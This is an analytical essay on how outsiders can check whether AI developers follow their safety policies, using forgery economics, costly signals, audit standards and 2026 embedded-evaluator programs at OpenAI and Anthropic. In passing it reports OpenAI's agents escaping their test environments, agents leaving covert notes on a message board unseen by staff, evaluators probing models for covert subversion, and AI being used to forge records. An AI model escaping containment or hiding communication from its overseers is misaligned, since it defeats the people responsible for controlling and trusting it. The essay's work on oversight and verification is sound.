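The computing cluster's job list is better evidence of how many tests a developer ran than the count in its system card, mainly because the list is harder to fake. We can judge any artifact the same way, by asking whether a developer that ignored its policy could also have produced it, and how much money or effort that would have taken.

### From forgery rates to probabilities

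In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, each claims that its safety committee approved a release in time, and half of them followed their policy. Of the 100 that complied, 95 can produce minutes showing the approval, and the other five lost theirs. Of the 100 that didn't comply, 20 forged such minutes. So 95 of the 115 developers with minutes complied, and seeing the minutes raises the probability of compliance from 50% to about 83%. If forgery becomes so easy that 80 of the non-compliant developers do it, 95 of the 175 with minutes complied, and the probability rises only to about 54%, even though the minutes may look the same.

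When documents are easy to forge, a missing one is also weaker evidence that a developer didn't comply. If the number of forgers rises from 20 to 80, the number of developers without minutes falls from 85 to 25. Five of them complied in either case, so the share that complied rises from 6% to 20%. The reader's prior belief matters too. Someone who starts out thinking that only one developer in five complies should be just 54% confident that a developer complied after seeing its minutes, even when forgery is rare.

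Almost any developer can produce benchmark scores. A developer that had skipped its safety tests could publish scores as good as a careful developer's. OpenAI noted in its launch post for Astra that each score was the highest at any effort setting. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that "it's better for their marketing."

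### Ten documents from one source

A developer may answer doubts about its minutes by producing nine more documents. Someone willing to forge the minutes is probably also willing to forge the test report they refer to, so the documents should not be treated as independent evidence. Doing so could greatly overstate their combined strength. If each has the same likelihood ratio as the minutes, 95/20 or 4.75, the ratios of all ten multiply to about 5.8 million.

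Suppose that one in ten non-compliant developers forges the whole file. Each of the other nine has an 11% chance of having any given document, independently of the rest. A single document still turns up at about 20% of non-compliant developers, as before. All ten documents turn up at 10% of them, nearly always because the developer forged the whole file. Compliant developers have all ten about 60% of the time, if they lose documents independently. The ratio for the complete file is therefore about 6, and the probability of compliance is 86%, compared with 83% for the minutes alone.

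One record from a separate source can raise the probability more than the nine extra documents do. If a cloud provider's record of the test runs has a ratio of 10, and the provider has no reason to help the developer lie, the combined ratio is about 60 and the probability rises to 98%.

### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer can learn from a diploma even if the education behind it is useless. In his example, some applicants are worth 2 to the employer and others are worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. Education level y costs the less able applicants y and the more able ones only y/2, because studying is easier for them. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

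Passing as able is worth 1 to any applicant. If y* is 1.5, the diploma costs an able applicant 0.75, so they get it, but it would cost a less able applicant 1.5, so they don't. The diploma separates the two groups whenever y* is between 1 and 2. A signal is informative when it costs honest senders less than being believed is worth and costs dishonest senders more.

For a developer, the cost of faking includes the expected punishment, which is the probability of getting caught multiplied by the penalty:

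cost to an honest developer < value of being believed < cost of forging + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

Suppose a developer gains $20 million in sales if customers believe it followed its safety policy for model M. A compliant developer spends $500,000 on keeping its test records and showing them to customers. A non-compliant one can forge the records for $50,000, with a 10% chance of getting caught. Under SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is $100,000, so forging costs $150,000 in all, far less than the $20 million in sales. With the same chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be about $200 million to deter the forgery. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which could be that large for a leading developer.

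Even when a forgery would be worthwhile for the company, it can be a bad choice for the employee who has to make it. The secretary who would have to backdate the minutes doesn't receive the $20 million, and anyone who falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

### What makes faking expensive

| Source of cost | What a forger would have to do for M | What makes it cheaper |
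|---|---|---|
| Effort | Write convincing logs, minutes and messages | AI writing tools |
| Collusion | Get the secretary, committee members and engineers to tell the same story | Small teams, or AI agents doing work that people used to do |
| Outsiders' records | Match customers' logs, invoices and the cloud provider's job records | Owning the data center, or choosing which outsiders to ask |
| Legal exposure | Risk fines, lawsuits and prison | Low penalties or little chance of discovery |
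| Forgone revenue | Actually hold M back and lose the sales | Having too few chips to serve M anyway |
| Mathematics | Find a different file with the same hash as one published in May | Nothing practical, though the original file may itself be false |

Collusion gets harder quickly as more people have to take part. If each person has a 90% chance of keeping quiet for a year, the chance that everyone does is 59% for five people and 12% for twenty. This assumes that they decide independently, which is optimistic because colleagues often have the same reasons to stay silent, such as shares in a company about to go public. Volkswagen's emissions software stayed secret for years although a number of employees knew about it.

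Outsiders' records are useful only if they come directly from the outsider, since a company can forge them too, as the payments company Wirecard did with bank confirmations. Unlike most evidence, a cryptographic proof is infeasible to fake even with a bigger budget, but this protection extends only to the particular fact the proof covers.

Forgone revenue differs from the other costs because a company can't fake a delay in selling a product if customers can see whether the product is on sale. The company can still give a false reason for the delay.

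### What AI does to the price of a forged file

A year of weekly committee minutes at 1,500 words each, plus a thousand 50-word staff messages, comes to 128,000 words. A human forger writing 1,000 words an hour would need more than three working weeks. A language model could write it all for about $17, even at $100 per million tokens. Checking for inconsistent details used to be a good way to catch a forger, but the model could also keep track of which committee member was on vacation in May and what the engineers called each checkpoint.

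Readers are unlikely to notice from the writing that an AI wrote a set of minutes. Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written short profiles for jobs, dating and lodging. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance, even though the models were much weaker than today's. Minutes are a different kind of text, but their formulaic style probably makes them easier to imitate.

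There is also evidence that people use AI to forge business documents. AppZen, which checks expense claims, told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that AI-generated receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted that September, compared with none the year before. That figure covers only detected fakes. There appears to be no public case of an AI developer forging its safety records this way.

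Placing forged files in backups and old email threads takes more than good writing, but AI agents may make that easier too. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents left each other notes on a message board for months without employees knowing. This shows that agents can leave a lot of material on a company's systems unnoticed, although the notes weren't forgeries. An AI developer can also use its own model and delete the record, whereas an outside forger who used a commercial model would leave a record with the model's provider.

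AI does not make it easier to change a customer's log, persuade a witness to commit perjury or alter a hash that outsiders already hold. As documents become easier to forge, an artifact's weight as evidence has to depend mostly on whether faking it would require steps like these. Honest developers also lose, because their real meeting minutes now persuade people less. Draft Rule 901(c) would not restore the minutes' weight outside a courtroom.

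### Costly signals in AI

If documents are cheap to fake, a developer can try to convince people by doing something expensive. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, brought this idea into the debate about AI. They borrowed it from the study of international relations, where governments also have reasons to bluff, and described four mechanisms:

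- **Tying hands:** making a public promise that would be costly to break
- **Sunk costs:** spending money up front that the sender can't get back
- **Installment costs:** committing to payments that continue, such as regular verification
- **Reducible costs:** paying up front for something that can pay for itself later, such as models that are easier to interpret

"Decoding Intentions" includes among its industry examples the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, which took time to write and disclosed embarrassing weaknesses. The paper argues that the rush other companies joined after OpenAI released ChatGPT overshadowed that signal. It considers Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until a similar product was on the market more effective. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, which makes the criticism of OpenAI more credible because she had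 something to lose by publishing it.

A safety policy is meant to constrain the company that adopts it, and SB 53 has since attached a legal penalty to breaking one. But the company can still loosen the policy. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its pause commitment in February, about half a year before the industry's first announced pauses.

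Companies also continue to send signals that require little of them. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading developers signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier," that asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). An endorsement commits a company to nothing until such a mechanism exists. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

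### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 looks like a costly signal. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research," and the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. On September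 1, OpenAI announced that it had restarted the large run on August 28 and considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

Nobody outside the company can easily confirm any of this. The three statements don't include the dates of the two-week pause, the names of the runs it stopped or its cost. Experts gave Forlini an estimate of $4 million to $15 million for OpenAI's spending on computing to investigate the Hugging Face hack, but that is not the cost of the pause. The press coverage adds little because the reports relied on OpenAI's posts and briefings, and five articles that repeat one company's statement count as one piece of evidence.

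Anthropic's pause in training shows how little outsiders can see. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic had insisted it didn't need to slow down because its safeguards were good enough. About two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in late July. If the pause was over when Anthropic announced it, it had probably begun before the Axios report. In that case, the public couldn't have distinguished a company that was pausing from one that wasn't.

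Still, OpenAI probably did pause. Hundreds of researchers would have noticed if their training runs had continued, and a false claim shortly before an expected public offering could lead to lawsuits from investors. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman also said that the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. That claim would be hard to maintain if the engineers were still doing their old jobs.

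It is less clear that the pause shows OpenAI followed its safety policy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, judged that the August 7 steps followed the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls, while the framework requires a broader halt until the standards for a Critical model are specified. In its August 18 post, OpenAI described defining stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, so it may not have finished specifying them when it let other Astra work continue.

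The two-week pause may not have been a response to Astra's rating. In September, OpenAI described it as coming after the Hugging Face incident, which happened in July. If the pause began in July, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra on August 6, it would be evidence of how OpenAI reacts to a break-in rather than how it applies the Critical threshold.

There are several reasons why a company that cared little about its policy might have paused anyway:

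- **Repairs.** OpenAI's agents had just escaped from its test environments, and any company in that position would stop some work to fix them.
- **Staff.** Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.
- **Publicity.** Nolan writes that the two companies seemed to be competing over which could look more attuned to safety, as both prepared to go public.
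- **Liability.** A pause after a hack makes a company look more responsible to a judge or regulator.
- **Computing capacity.** Smaller training runs and work on products continued, so OpenAI could have used the idle chips for something else, which would have made the pause cheaper.

The need for repairs explains the first days of the pause better than it explains why OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until August 28 while it gathered evidence of alignment. Publicity and pressure from staff might explain the longer hold. Suppose that in OpenAI's position, 90% of developers that meant to follow their policy would have paused, and 60% of those that didn't mean to would have too. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 50% prior that OpenAI meant to follow its policy to 60%. These percentages are guesses, but a much lower pause rate for the second group would be hard to justify so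 soon after the hack.

Toner called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios, and argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. That goal is sensible but harder to check than a fixed delay, because the developer decides when it has had enough time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the standard during the pause.

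### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders could more easily check that Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview, because they couldn't buy it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available and first needed safeguards that could block its most dangerous outputs (quoted by Willison). It gave access to about 150 selected organizations that would use the model to secure software, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, in June, after adding extensive safety controls, according to Barlow's *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’* (2026).

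Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of what was then its most capable model. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the program, according to Quartz (2026). The credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, because $100 million is the maximum and Anthropic pays only for the computing behind each credit. The credits also introduced the model to large organizations that might later pay for it.

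Limited computing capacity is the most serious rival explanation. If Anthropic couldn't have served the model to everyone, it gave up little by restricting it. The website mythos.one, a weak source, reports that leaked materials described Mythos as needing substantially more computing than Anthropic's Opus models. But in June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and kept Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions, for selected users. A chip shortage could explain why the public had to wait until June, but not why Anthropic treated two models of the same class differently. Records of Anthropic's spare capacity in April and May would help settle the question.

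Publicity may also have been a factor, since claiming that a product is too powerful to sell is very effective advertising. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card for Mythos Preview, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling. But such warnings also had a downside for Anthropic, since some of its investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone them down, according to Axios. Another investor found them credible.

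OpenAI's later limits on Astra show that a restriction can also fit a business plan. OpenAI gave only a small group full access to the model's cyber capabilities. It also regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). Because OpenAI can sell access to approved defenders, the limits cost it less than withholding the model altogether would have.

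If a safety policy requires a company to restrict a dangerous model, and the company holds the model back because it fears being sued, it has still complied. Liability law is meant to deter companies in this way. The motive does matter for predicting what the company will do when a lawsuit is unlikely.

### Sincerity without compliance

Costly acts may show only that a developer is sincere, not that it follows its policy. A company can spend heavily on safety and still miss a test that its policy requires. When Anthropic announced its restriction, the passage Willison quotes gave the need for better safeguards as the reason and didn't cite any clause of Anthropic's safety policy. Even if the decision was wise and costly, it may not be evidence that Anthropic followed a particular rule.

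The objection is largely right. Suppose sincere developers comply with a given clause 80% of the time and insincere ones 50% of the time. A reader who thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or insincere should put its chance of compliance at 65%. If an expensive pause persuades the reader that the developer is 75% likely to be sincere, the chance of compliance rises only to 72.5%. A dated test record for that clause could easily raise that chance by more.

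An act that takes up a lot of a company's resources is also weak evidence of what the company did earlier. Stratechery's interviewer pointed out to Brockman that OpenAI had been talking about the dangers of cyber-capable models since February but had not used such models to check whether its own test environment was secure. Brockman replied that the environment had protections, that OpenAI had built a more secure one early in the year, and that earlier models would have found much less. That may be true, but moving engineers to security after the hack doesn't show how carefully OpenAI worked before it.

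A developer's sacrifices are better evidence of compliance when its policy calls for them. Under clause 4, delaying M until the misuse monitor passed would be part of complying, and customers could see that M stayed off the market. A developer could make a pause count in the same way by announcing in advance which result would trigger it, which runs would stop and what would let them restart. It could then let a cloud provider confirm when the chips stopped working on those runs.

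### Small developers

Another objection is that expensive signals favor rich companies. A small developer can't give away $100 million in credits or write 244 pages about every model, however carefully it follows its policy. In Spence's terms, the signal may cost it more than being believed is worth. Suppose a signal costs $10 million, and being believed is worth $50 million to a large developer and $5 million to a small one. The small developer won't send the signal even if it followed its policy, so the signal's absence is almost no evidence that it didn't.

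This is a good reason not to demand expensive evidence for its own sake. In Spence's example, requiring any level of education between 1 and 2 separates the applicants, but requiring 1.9 wastes nearly twice as much of the able applicants' effort as requiring just over 1. In work on animal signals, Michael Lachmann, Szabolcs Számadó and Carl Bergstrom (2001) showed that honest signals can take little effort as long as dishonest ones carry a penalty, for instance because others punish a liar. The extra burden on the dishonest sender is therefore what matters.

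Some of the best evidence that a developer follows its safety policy is easy to produce honestly and hard to fake. A developer that ran its tests already has the logs, and publishing their hash takes almost no work. It can then let a customer choose which three test runs to inspect. This takes an honest developer an afternoon, but a dishonest one would have to forge every run in advance. Penalties can follow the same principle if they rise with revenue, since a fixed $1 million fine could ruin a startup but would hardly matter to OpenAI. SB 53's stricter duties don't apply to small developers, but their customers and insurers may still ask for proof. Those customers and insurers should ask for the kinds that an honest small company can afford.

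## Auditors, embedded evaluators and employees as witnesses

A customer who picks three test runs to inspect is doing a small part of a financial auditor's job. Auditors also judge a company mostly from papers that the company wrote, and their profession has agreed on which papers to trust more. The rules are in ISA 500, the audit evidence standard used in many countries, and AS 1105, the equivalent standard for audits of companies listed in the United States.

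### How auditors rank evidence

Under the auditing standards ISA 500 and AS 1105, evidence that auditors obtain themselves is generally more reliable than evidence they are given. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is better than the company's own, and an original is better than a copy or a scan. The company's records are more reliable when its controls over them work. ISA 500 also ranks documents above spoken answers, and AS 1105 doesn't let auditors rely on employees' statements alone to conclude that a control works.

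Suppose an auditor wants to know whether model M's misuse monitor passed its test before the release on June 10. A manager's assurance is the weakest evidence. A screenshot of the result is a little better, and watching an engineer pull the result from the testing system is better still. The cloud provider could send its job records directly to the auditor, although it may know only that a job ran, not what the job tested.

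The auditor could also rerun the test, which gives the most direct evidence. But a pass in September doesn't show that the monitor passed in June. The ranking orders evidence only by reliability, so the auditor still has to check that the evidence answers the question.

### Wirecard's missing money

Wirecard, the German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in cash that probably never existed. It said a trustee held the money in Asian bank accounts. In June 2020 the *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone at least three years without asking Singapore's OCBC Bank directly whether it held the cash. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

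By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said the account documents were fake, and Wirecard filed for insolvency on June 25, 2020. Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

A bank's confirmation is normally strong evidence because the bank is an outsider with little reason to lie. It loses that advantage if the company under audit, or someone the company hired, handles it before the auditor does. Under auditing standards, auditors should therefore send the request themselves and get the reply directly from the bank. Someone checking M should likewise request the job list from the cloud provider and receive it directly, using contact details that didn't come from the developer.

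### Controls on paper and in use

A control is a step that a company builds into its work so that people follow a rule. For clause 4, one control might be deployment software that blocks the launch of a model without the committee's approval. Auditors test a control's design by asking whether it would prevent a breach if everyone used it as intended. They test its operation by checking whether it worked throughout a period, including on days when staff were in a hurry.

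Many technology companies already pay for both kinds of test through SOC 2 reports, which they give customers as assurance about security. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how those controls operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

| Control for clause 4 | Test of design | Test of operation |
|---|---|---|
| No launch without the committee's approval | Try to launch a dummy model without one | Match every launch in the past year to an approval, and look at each use of the emergency override |
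| Pass marks set before the tests | Find out who can change a pass mark | Compare the dates of the pass marks with the dates of the tests |
| A new test after any change to a safeguard | Check that the procedure covers settings files | Pick 25 changes at random and look for the test after each |

The sample of 25 is large enough to detect frequent skipping of the test, but not occasional skipping. If staff skipped the test after 10% of changes, an auditor would have about a 7% chance of missing every case. If they skipped it after 2%, that chance would be about 60%. Major releases are few enough for an auditor to check each one, but four releases without an exception are little evidence of how well the control would work in a fifth.

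### Reviewing compliance with a safety policy

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, worked out how an outsider could check a developer against its own policy, leaving aside whether the policy is good enough. They divide the reviewer's sources into four kinds:

- **Structural:** how the company intends to govern itself, from public documents and organization charts
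- **Procedural:** how it turns those intentions into procedures, from internal reports and system documentation
- **Operational:** whether people carry the procedures out, from staff interviews and outside inquiries
- **Technical:** what its models and systems show, from monitoring systems and code

For M, structural sources would show that a safety committee exists, and procedural sources might show that it received a report on the misuse monitor. An interview could reveal that the test was still running when the committee met. The technical record dates the first pass to June 11.

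The reviewer can then apply the policy as written, translate it into controls and check each one, or translate it into processes and rate the maturity of each. Controls seem best for a clause like clause 4, because each control has a yes-or-no answer. A maturity rating might suit a promise to "continually improve" security, but a company that released M a day early could still score well on maturity.

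Homewood and colleagues also suggest three levels of ambition for a review. In a minimalist review, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads only structural sources and applies the policy as written, and the company announces only that a review took place. A more ambitious review happens every year and includes an evaluation firm. The reviewers also read internal reports, interview staff and use a short list of controls, and the company publishes the overall result. A comprehensive review brings in experts on the risks, covers all four kinds of source and ends in a public summary. At both higher levels, the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

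The minimalist version would be cheap and might help a company prepare for a better one, but it is almost worthless as evidence, because a developer that released M early would have the same organization chart as one that waited. Homewood and colleagues themselves warn that an inaccurate review can create a false sense of security.

Deeper reviews create a different risk, which is that reviewers may leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest borrowing precautions from other industries, such as logging which files a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive papers in a reading room.

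### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit can support. At higher levels, auditors see more and make fewer assumptions. The last column describes the trust that each level still requires.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor still takes on trust |
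|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline | Much of what the company supplies, and most of what happens outside the system under audit |
| AAL-2 | Near-term goal for the leading companies | Fewer of the company's statements, but still that it hasn't hidden or faked important records |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Less again, though a serious deception could still succeed |
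| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The auditor's own skill and tools, but no longer the company's honesty on anything material |

An AAL-1 auditor could test M's safeguards thoroughly and never learn about the unlogged preview on June 3. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to find it, because they would also review governance records and interview staff. To rule out such a preview, an auditor would need independent records of every route to M. That is roughly AAL-4, so for now even a careful audit that finds no problems does not rule out deception.

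Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each one to list its assumptions and lapse when one fails. If auditors assessed M's misuse monitor at a blocking limit of 30, their conclusion should lapse when the developer raises the limit to 60.

Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organizations that audit or evaluate AI, so they stand to gain if audits become common. Their admission that the two highest levels aren't feasible yet is more credible because it makes their services harder to sell.

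### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would, among other things, "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same month, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

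Anthropic went first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The team has six people, company equipment and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Сизов adds in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

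On November 16, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo set out its plans in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
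|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception |
| What the company can remove | Material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
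| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR's main job at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and it sets its own priorities within that job. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mostly report to OpenAI's researchers to help them make improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That role may be useful to OpenAI, but it is the least like an audit of the four.

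None of these four jobs is to check whether OpenAI followed its safety policy. Apollo, for example, will test the claim that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use." That claim is about the models, though the evidence could also help show whether OpenAI complied with a clause that requires monitoring. The claim is also hard to support, because an attempt that OpenAI's monitors missed might not be in the records Apollo receives.

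The most serious restriction on Transluce is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a clause on protections when OpenAI uses a model internally. If Transluce found a problem of that kind in an unreleased OpenAI model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the unredacted report, but it couldn't tell the public.

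OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Even a short delay can matter when customers are deciding whether to use the assessed model.

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and workspace. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

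Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. This is uncomfortably close to what went wrong at Wirecard, because evidence that Apollo obtained directly has to pass through OpenAI before readers see it. The problem is less serious because Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest, and because an attestation is a formal company statement that an opponent could later use against OpenAI in court. Still, an engineer who has to be approved before talking may say less.

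### What METR has published about Anthropic

METR's earlier reviews show that an evaluator with good access can find weaknesses in a developer's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no." METR based its own conclusion partly on later evidence, including its own tests.

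METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to a finding on compliance. On November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time." Crossing the threshold would breach Anthropic's policy only if the company then failed to do what the policy requires, so this isn't a finding of a breach. But METR, an outsider that had seen private evidence, was less sure than Anthropic that the models were below the threshold. Readers learned this nearly four months after July 15.

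METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August report with the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. Readers of the public version could not have known the figure was so close to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

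Readers can't check most of METR's own reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

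Redactions needn't be this heavy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR was able to state that it had flagged every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the October agreement limits redactions to set categories. METR's first reports under the narrower terms should show whether those terms reduce redactions in practice.

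Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, would rather have evaluators produce and publish much more evidence. Publishing it would also let other scientists judge the evaluators. This argument is convincing for questions such as whether a model is aligned, where no agreed test exists. It is less convincing for clause 4, because an auditor doesn't need a science of alignment to find out whether a committee approved a release before customers got the model.

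Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's criticism of two Anthropic reports is some evidence against the worry about social ties, but not against the worry about authority. Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators.

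### When the audited party chooses and pays

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with a high potential to pollute had to get yearly audits from private firms, which the plants chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for a random selection of about half of 473 plants.

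The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where real readings were much rarer. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The difference held even for auditors who worked under both sets of rules, so it didn't arise only because the new system attracted more honest people. The plants under the new rules also cut their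 pollution.

These figures show that a clean audit can be very weak evidence of compliance. Under the old rules, 41 of every 100 plants were within the limit, but 93 got a clean report. Even if every plant the auditors flagged was over the limit, a clean report raised the chance that a plant complied only from 41% to 44%.

The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from who paid the auditors and how much from the repeat measurements. It is also easier to remeasure pollution than to recheck a judgment about an AI model's autonomy. Still, a system for AI audits could copy most of the trial's design. A public body could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team rerun a random tenth of the tests. This matters for the yearly audits that Illinois now requires, because an auditor can be formally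 independent and still depend on the client's goodwill.

Refusing payment removes only some of that dependence. OpenAI selected its assessors, approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on each request for more access. A broader assessment is planned for early 2027, but its details aren't final. An assessor that wants the next assignment has a reason to soften its criticism. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

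### What employees can see

Employees can know things no auditor thought to ask about. The sales engineer who set up M's preview on June 3 knows the preview happened, and a member of the safety committee knows whether anyone mentioned the monitor. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't told senior managers, but they warn that staff may censor themselves.

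SB 53's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Because breaking the safety policy breaks the act, a report that the company skipped a test required by its policy can qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

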